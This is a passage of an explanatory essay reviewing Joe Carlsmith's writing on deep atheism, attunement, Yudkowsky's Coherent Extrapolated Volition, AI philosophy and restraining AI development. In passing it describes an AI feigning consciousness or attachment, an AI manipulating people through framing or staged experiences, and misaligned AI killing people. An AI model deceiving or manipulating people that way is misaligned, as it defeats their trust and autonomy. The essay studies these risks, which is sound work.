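This rereading gives up what Lewis wanted most from the Tao, a standard by which a wicked conditioner is wrong whatever he feels. A conditioner could feel deeply attuned while doing something monstrous, so something else has to restrain him. Carlsmith points to ordinary norms about how we influence each other: whether people consent, understand what they are getting into, and can leave, and whether we offer them an argument or alter their neurons.

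Carlsmith thinks these norms may also apply to AI training, since developers repeatedly adjust a model's internal connections. If the model already has values and moral standing, they may be doing to it what the intruder does to Alice. He thinks self-defence could justify this, for instance if the AI would otherwise kill people, but he finds it much harder to justify rewriting a peaceful AI just to make it more like us.

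### A future without attunement

A friend of Carlsmith's who leans towards moral realism fears that anti-realists will build AIs in their own self-image. The friend pictures "Hume-bots", agents that pursue whatever preferences they have without ever asking whether anything is worth wanting. Carlsmith thinks the friend is too confident about realism but shares the fear. Anti-realists have reason to share it too. If one of the things we care about most is being changed by what we find in the world, machines that perfectly carried out our present preferences would still leave out part of what we wanted.

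So Carlsmith imagines a good future as a civilisation that keeps adjusting, as a plant grows towards the light, rather than one where somebody works out the right values and then executes them. He quotes Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, who would use technology to relieve hunger and sickness but otherwise have people change slowly, by talking things over and raising new generations. Christiano says that being able to make a person much smarter doesn't mean you need to.

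An obvious comparison for attunement is Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), which proposed that a superintelligence should work out what humanity would want if we were better informed, thought more quickly, were closer to the people we'd like to be, and "had grown up farther together". Yudkowsky starts with Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so in a sense Fred wants box B. It is harder to say what Fred wants when the AI has to consult a version of him who has learned and matured for years, and whom the present Fred might not recognise.

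Yudkowsky therefore makes the AI cautious. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves will value cheesecake for reasons we can't understand. The AI shouldn't start filling people's lives with cheesecake, but it should probably stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes we have. Where the future depends on decisions humanity hasn't made yet, the AI should leave the options open and wait.

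This is closer to the tree than to a fixed list of values, and Carlsmith sees a similarity to Lewis in it. But Yudkowsky's AI predicts how we would grow up, whereas a tree has to do its own growing. Smith's story suggests why that might matter. To predict when she was at college that she would come to love *Blue*, you would have had to foresee the marriage, the wedding and the stop at the abbey. Had her life gone differently, she might have gone on hating it. Yudkowsky calls this kind of unpredictability "spread". If much of moral growth is this unpredictable, his AI would mostly have to wait for us to do the growing ourselves.

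The distance between earlier and later wishes can also be very large. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* compares a hunter-gatherer who wants to become chief with a computer scientist who wants to know whether a huge random board in Conway's Game of Life, a simple grid simulation, could die out. It's hard to see how anyone would get from the first wish to the second without the history in between. But a civilisation can also change for the worse, and one that changes slowly needs some protection from rivals that change faster.

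### AIs that have to reflect

In a civilisation with powerful AIs, humans won't do all of the moral reflection. In a later essay, *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Carlsmith argues that AIs will constantly have to extend our concepts to cases we have never faced. He compares this to asking whether it is acceptable to use pigs in medical experiments. There may be no objectively correct way to extend our morality to that question, but we might still care that an AI does it our way, even though we can't say exactly what that is.

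Carlsmith expects sufficiently advanced AIs to be capable of attunement, and worries more about whether they will be disposed to it. In the car, Zadie Smith could know that millions of people enjoyed Joni Mitchell without enjoying the music herself. Similarly, an AI could know in great detail what matters to us without caring about it.

Forethought's *Can AI do philosophy?* is also optimistic that AIs will be capable of philosophy, since developers will be training them to think clearly about important subjects, whereas humans acquired their philosophical ability without anyone aiming at it. It's less clear how anyone would check the results. In a Forethought discussion, participants consider testing AIs on cases where we're confident of the answer, but one thinks we should also ask whether the AIs' basic norms of reasoning seem plausible in themselves. Carlsmith notes that you can eventually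 score a forecast, but you never get that kind of feedback in ethics. He suggests training on examples of people reasoning well in live situations, and studying how AIs change their views when they have a safe place to reflect.

People disagree about how much of this we need to settle in advance. *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* holds that a good long-term future requires right answers to many questions that are hard for us. It originally listed three ways to get them: solve the problems ourselves first, understand philosophical reasoning well enough to program it, or have AIs learn it from humans. Carlsmith agrees that the questions matter but denies that we must answer them now, or even know how we eventually will. You don't need subtle philosophy to see that an AI shouldn't kill everyone. Developers could begin with AIs that follow instructions and don't go rogue, then use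 their help with the harder questions. Such an AI sounds rather like a Hume-bot, but the plan would still let the rest of civilisation keep growing.

The problem of manipulation can't be postponed, though. Carlsmith imagines an AI that can tell that your answer will depend on how it presents a question. It can't just ask you which presentation is fair, because it would have to choose how to present that question too. Attunement makes the problem worse. Smith says you need to lower your defences before something new can reach you, and people with lowered defences are easier to manipulate. An AI that could predict what would strike you as beautiful or holy could arrange an experience like the one at Tintern Abbey, and you might not be able to tell it from a genuine one.

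## Loving the world without trusting it

Carlsmith worried that his praise of receptivity might make readers forget that lowered defences are dangerous around anything that can exploit them. He had begun the series with a man who was eaten by a grizzly bear, partly as a reminder of this danger. In the last essay, *Loving a world you don't trust* (2024), he praises the active, controlling side that he calls yang, then says how much of deep atheism he accepts.

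### What Carlsmith keeps of deep atheism

The earlier essays set green mainly against black, the colour of power. Carlsmith now says black is great, at least without the ego and the wish to dominate. He admires its seriousness. Yudkowsky likes to cite the swordsman Miyamoto Musashi, who warned that a fighter who thinks only of striking or springing will fail to cut the enemy. Somebody who says they care about the poor but never asks whether their donations help makes a similar mistake. Green tends to soften distinctions, which doesn't help when your friends will die if you get the answer wrong.

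Green also tends to see death and decay as part of some larger harmony. Deep atheists owe nature no loyalty, so they can say that a bad thing is simply bad. Yudkowsky does this in his essay about the death of his brother Yehuda, where he refuses to say that Yehuda is at rest and counts 1.8 deaths a second across the world. Carlsmith thinks you should try to understand whatever you are fighting, but you often have to fight cancer or an invading army before you understand it. While he was writing the series, something reminded him how much pain there is, and he lost his taste for a passage he had been writing about yin.

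Carlsmith also praises a scene in Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction in which Harry faces a dementor, a creature that drains the warmth out of people. Wizards normally keep dementors off by thinking of something happy, which conjures a glowing animal, but Harry can't do this. Instead, he looks straight at the dementor, recognises it as death, and thinks of a distant future in which people have abolished death. His spell takes the shape of a human being and destroys the dementor. Carlsmith calls it the best scene in the book, though he finds Harry too contemptuous and says he isn't trying to settle whether death is bad.

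Carlsmith calls the attitude he likes best here humanism, by which he means taking adult responsibility for improving an indifferent world. He pictures people around a campfire on a dark night, keeping it alight and learning to see further. The name is a little misleading, since humanists can care about animals, and even a misaligned AI could be a humanist. Humanists don't have to be atheists either, but if God existed, they would still want to judge him before obeying. The campfire picture also makes green look small, because even a forest full of animals eating each other is cosy compared with the rest of space.

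Carlsmith's main example is Tony Kushner's play *Angels in America*. Prior Walter has AIDS in New York in the 1980s, when the disease was almost always fatal. An angel tells him that God has abandoned heaven and that humanity must stop moving and exploring. Later, in heaven, the angels try to persuade him that death would be a mercy. Prior has watched his friends die and knows what is coming, but he asks for more life. Carlsmith adds that people have since made progress on some of the play's troubles, and that AIDS deaths worldwide have halved since 2005.

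Carlsmith therefore mostly agrees with deep atheism. He accepts that honest inquirers can't rule out in advance that the world is horrible, and that what we know of death and nature should end some kinds of trust. Moral anti-realism is by far his best guess, though he is less sure of it than some deep atheists are, and he wants us to be able to notice if it is false. He would decide case by case how far to trust something. But he broadly agrees that you can't count on nature or bare intelligence to end up good, and he thinks deep atheists can accept most of the gentleness and respect he recommends elsewhere.

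### Trust is a forecast

You may love your five-year-old son very much, but you wouldn't put him in charge of your finances. There is nothing inconsistent about this. Trusting him with money means predicting what he would do with it, and loving him doesn't. Carlsmith makes the same point about the world as a whole:

1. To trust something, in the sense that matters here, is to expect that it will end up good if you leave it alone.
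2. That is a forecast, so you should settle it by looking at the evidence.
3. Love, reverence, loyalty and forgiveness are not forecasts.
4. So once you have settled the forecast, it is still an open question how to feel about the world.

This seems right, but it shows only that deep atheists can love the world without getting any facts wrong, and doesn't give them a reason to love it. It also doesn't answer most of the argument for control, which started from the idea that letting go requires trust. Loving parents still keep control of the finances. Love may change what you want control for and how gently you use it, but you would still want a good deal of it.

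People who agree about the facts can respond to them very differently. Annie Dillard and Carlsmith each saw an eclipse and knew when the sun would come back. Dillard wrote about hers, a total eclipse, as though everyone watching from the hilltops had died. Carlsmith came away with a sense of nature's silence, and he finds that this silence makes the world easier to love.

Carlsmith arranges such responses along a rough line. At one end is the horror writer H. P. Lovecraft, who thought that we live on "a placid island of ignorance" and that if science showed us the whole picture, we would go mad or flee into a new dark age. At the other end is the astronomer Carl Sagan, who looked into the same darkness with wonder. People in the middle feel little about reality as a whole. Carlsmith remembers a speaker at a student atheist club who suggested that ultimate frisbee could replace the meaning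 that religion provides. Carlsmith thinks this leaves out something important.

Carlsmith puts himself near Sagan and calls this attitude "existential positive", which means revering and affirming reality whether or not you expect it to turn out well. He admits that placing attitudes on a single line is too simple, because someone who finds the universe pointless and someone who never thinks about it would both end up in the middle, though they have little in common.

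### How to love something with faults

It's easy to feel reverence for the stars, but harder to say how someone with this attitude should respond to everything that is wrong with the world. Carlsmith offers several models of such a response.

The psychoanalyst Erich Fromm distinguished two archetypes of parental love: father love, in which the parent assesses the child and gives love according to merit, and mother love, in which the parent stays engaged after finding a fault. Actual mothers and fathers can show either, and Carlsmith suggests "assessment love" and "acceptance love" for readers who dislike the gendered names. Both parents may know the same things about the child and keep the same amount of money out of reach, but the one showing mother love doesn't push the child away.

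G. K. Chesterton called his own acceptance of the world a kind of patriotism. You would leave a miserable lodging house, but he saw the world as his family's fortress, and its misery gave him more reason to stay and put it right. He thought people should both hate and love the world heartily, rather than settle for a grumbling compromise between the two. Prior does something like this when he leaves heaven. His illness had vanished there, but he takes it back with him because earth is his home.

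A separate idea is that the world is innocent, which depends on there being no creator who meant any harm. If you are angry about something cruel in nature, such as a parasite, you can trace it back to genes, and the genes to chemistry, without ever reaching anyone who intended the pain. Yudkowsky similarly says that he doesn't believe the universe is evil. Carlsmith finds that thinking this way loosens his anger. It's a fairly thin comfort, though, because the lack of intent is also what frightened Lovecraft. It also doesn't excuse people, who often know that they are causing pain.

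Carlsmith discusses forgiveness as a response to people, and returns to *Angels in America* for an example. Roy Cohn, a lawyer who helped send Ethel Rosenberg to the electric chair, is dying of AIDS. Her ghost comes to see whether she can forgive him and finds that she can only enjoy his misery. He then tricks her into singing to him by pretending to be a frightened child calling for his mother, and dies without repenting. His nurse, Belize, wants someone to say Kaddish, the Jewish prayer for the dead. Louis, a secular Jew who hates Cohn, refuses, then tries, and can't remember the words. The ghost appears and speaks them with him, and they both end the prayer by calling Cohn a son of a bitch.

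The scene supports Carlsmith's claim that you can forgive someone without thinking any better of them, since nobody in it has changed their mind about Cohn. But Cohn is dead, and Carlsmith concedes that forgiveness is easier once you've won and can be the wrong response to evil that is still winning. These limits matter a good deal for anyone who hopes to take the same attitude towards a future danger.

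### Choosing part of what the world is

Carlsmith thinks the most basic reason to affirm the world is that it contains beauty, love and joy. He doesn't rely on this reason, because we have seen only part of the history of one small planet, and nobody knows how much of each there is in total.

He adds that the answer depends partly on us. If we are part of reality, then what we do is part of what reality turns out to be like. By being gentle and just, we add gentleness and justice to reality or, in Carlsmith's religious language, we are "creating God as we go". Deep atheists often talk instead as if they were standing outside nature, judging and fighting it.

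The claim that we help determine what reality is like is true, but almost trivially, since it is true of a torturer too. It therefore gives no more guidance about what to choose than "follow nature" does, and no assurance that we will choose well. But it does undermine one kind of despair, in which we conclude that the world is already bad without counting our own conduct as evidence.

### Could you love a hell?

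One could object that Carlsmith loves only the good parts of the world. It would be strange to revere genocide or dementia, but if you leave those out, you seem to love music and starlight rather than reality as a whole.

Carlsmith largely concedes this. People revere particular things, such as old abbeys or light in the trees, and seldom revere parasites. He also accepts that reality could turn out to be as horrible as our evidence allows. If it were a hell, he says, we should destroy it. You could love the people trapped there and what the place might have been, but you couldn't love what it is without betraying your own heart. He concludes that most loyalties need limits, and that talk of unconditional love easily becomes sloppy.

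This makes Carlsmith's love for the world conditional, which creates some trouble for the models he borrows. Chesterton says that a thing's sadness is a reason to love it more, but if that had no limit, a hell would deserve the most love. Somebody has to judge when the world has become too bad, and that is the role of father love. Mother love can affect how long you stay and how you treat what you find, but it isn't enough on its own. The feeling also depends partly on the forecast. If Carlsmith learned that nearly everything beyond the earth was a torture chamber and would remain one, he would presumably have to stop affirming reality as a whole, though he could still love his friends.

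Another difficulty is that other people may not share the attitude. One commenter on the essay felt no loyalty to the universe on reading Chesterton, and asked whether Carlsmith was describing his own psychology or recommending it to everyone. The commenter also pointed out that Chinese rulers had encouraged subjects to feel towards them as they would towards a parent, which suggests some caution about extending family feelings to larger things. Carlsmith's essay reads mostly as an invitation. He tells readers who dislike words such as "holy" that they can do without them, and asks only for some intensity of meaning that has love in it.

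### How far is this from Yudkowsky?

By this point Carlsmith and Yudkowsky look rather close. Carlsmith takes several of his best examples from Yudkowsky and, at least some of the time, places Yudkowsky on Sagan's side of the line. A LessWrong reviewer who voted for every post in the series in the 2024 review tends to agree with what Carlsmith argues directly, but rejects "anti-Yudkowsky" messages that the series hints at or that others have read into it.

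Carlsmith adds to Yudkowsky by arguing at length against general distrust and against handing the universe to one set of values. But he doesn't offer a more comforting account of nature or of AI, and the last essay contains almost nothing to support the view that Yudkowsky was too gloomy about the danger.

The physicist Michael Nielsen, who calls himself an optimistic cosmist, takes a more hopeful view in *Notes on deep atheism* (2025). He agrees that the laws of physics don't look friendly, but he finds it astonishing that they allow small physical systems like humans to do mathematics, discover simple theories that work, and use them to make their surroundings safer. We can easily imagine universes where nobody could understand or control anything, but in ours immune systems and courts of law are possible, and several billion people will live past seventy.

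Nielsen himself points out a weakness in his view, since nobody could be around to think about a universe that didn't allow this much. His optimism is also partly a claim about what the universe permits, so events could count against it. Carlsmith's love doesn't depend on a good forecast, so it can survive a much worse one than Nielsen's optimism can. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has suggested that many civilisations may eventually discover a technology that destroys them. If so, the features that let us build safe places also ensure that we lose them. Nielsen says that the prospect of artificial superintelligence is now testing his habitual optimism.

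### The man who loved bears

Timothy Treadwell spent thirteen summers among grizzly bears in a national park in Alaska. He petted them, talked to them and often said he would die for them. He refused to carry bear spray or put an electric fence around his camp. In 2003 a bear killed and ate him and his girlfriend. Werner Herzog later made a documentary from Treadwell's footage, and saw in the bears' faces only a "half-bored interest in food".

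In the first essay of the series, Carlsmith uses Treadwell's story to think about AI. He believes Treadwell was right to see the bears as fellow creatures. A bear can probably suffer, and it still matters even if it might eat you. Treadwell's mistake was to expect the bears to return his feelings. A man who helped clean up the site said Treadwell had acted as if the bears were people in costumes. If Treadwell had loved the bears just as much but carried the mace, he would have been more likely to survive, and the bears would have lost very little.

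Carlsmith thinks people who worry about AI risk sometimes make Herzog's mistake instead. They describe the dangerous machine as an empty optimiser, so that being killed by it sounds like a factory accident. But an AI might kill you whether or not it can feel anything, just as an army may have to fight enemy soldiers who have frightened families at home.

With AI, both mistakes are easier to make. Carlsmith says AIs will come in human costumes, because developers train them to seem human, and an AI may also have reasons to appear more conscious or more attached to us than it is. So we can't tell what we owe an AI from how warm or strange it seems. The comparison with bears may also make precautions seem less harmful and easier than they are. Bear mace doesn't change a bear's character, but training changes an AI's values, which may wrong the AI if it has moral standing. Bear mace also works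 on bears, while nobody has an equivalent for a superintelligence, and caring about the AI doesn't tell us how to develop one.

### From attitudes to brakes

The LessWrong reviewer similarly complains that it would be good to deal with superintelligence through niceness and respect for boundaries, but "no such viable plan exists". Carlsmith never claimed to have one. He writes in his introduction to the series that philosophy can be "distracting candy" for people who would rather avoid the technical problems, and that we may well all die if we fail at some of those problems.

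Carlsmith's practical advice is in a later work, *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), which he wrote as an employee of Anthropic but speaking only for himself. He starts from the fact that safety research takes time, and argues that if developers need more time than a race allows, people who refuse to slow down are in effect planning to die. He wants governments to "build the brakes", that is, to gain the ability to restrain AI development before they know whether they will need it.

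Carlsmith thinks people are too quick to assume that rival countries can't help racing to build superintelligence. Suppose the chance of extinction is 50% if your country builds it first, 60% if your rival does, and 10% if neither of you rushes. If you expect your rival to rush, you have a reason to rush too. But if you expect your rival to hold back, rushing would raise the risk from 10% to 50%, and winning may not be worth that. Each side could then prefer to do whatever the other does, so a mutual slowdown would be stable once each expected the other to slow down. The reasoning fails if one government thinks the danger is imaginary.

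Delaying superintelligence also has downsides, because a safe one might cure diseases and prevent other disasters. Carlsmith roughly estimates that 0.75% of people die each year and that civilisation runs a 0.1% annual risk of an existential catastrophe unrelated to AI. Even if superintelligence would end both, another year of delay is worth it if it cuts the risk from misalignment by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage points. He thinks achieving that reduction each year should be quite easy for a few years, though perhaps not for decades. This assumes that governments can start and stop a pause sensibly.

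Within a single country, he would make it illegal to take the next dangerous step until a neutral body had certified that it met clear safety standards, much as regulators do for aircraft. He prefers a standing system like this to one long pause, and wants researchers to use the time gained for alignment, with AIs doing much of the work. He disagrees with campaigners who would mostly give up on technical safety and put nearly all their effort into slowing AI development.

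Agreements between countries are harder. Inspectors can look for large collections of AI chips, which come from very few suppliers, but they can't easily find a secret research team. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a rogue project with a tenth of the leader's computing power would catch up with a paused leader in a little over two years. He concludes that a large coalition could probably enforce a pause of a few years, and maybe a fair bit longer.

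Restraining AI development raises the earlier worry about control again. To be confident that nobody anywhere was doing forbidden research, inspectors would need frightening powers of surveillance. A country that enforced the rules through military dominance would begin to resemble the Gardener whom Scott Alexander wanted to install over the universe. Carlsmith lists this concentration of power among his central concerns, along with the chance that democracies would lose ground to authoritarian rivals. He still wants a serious effort to make restraint possible, but he allows that the available ways of slowing down could do more harm than good, even while a significant risk from misaligned AI remains.
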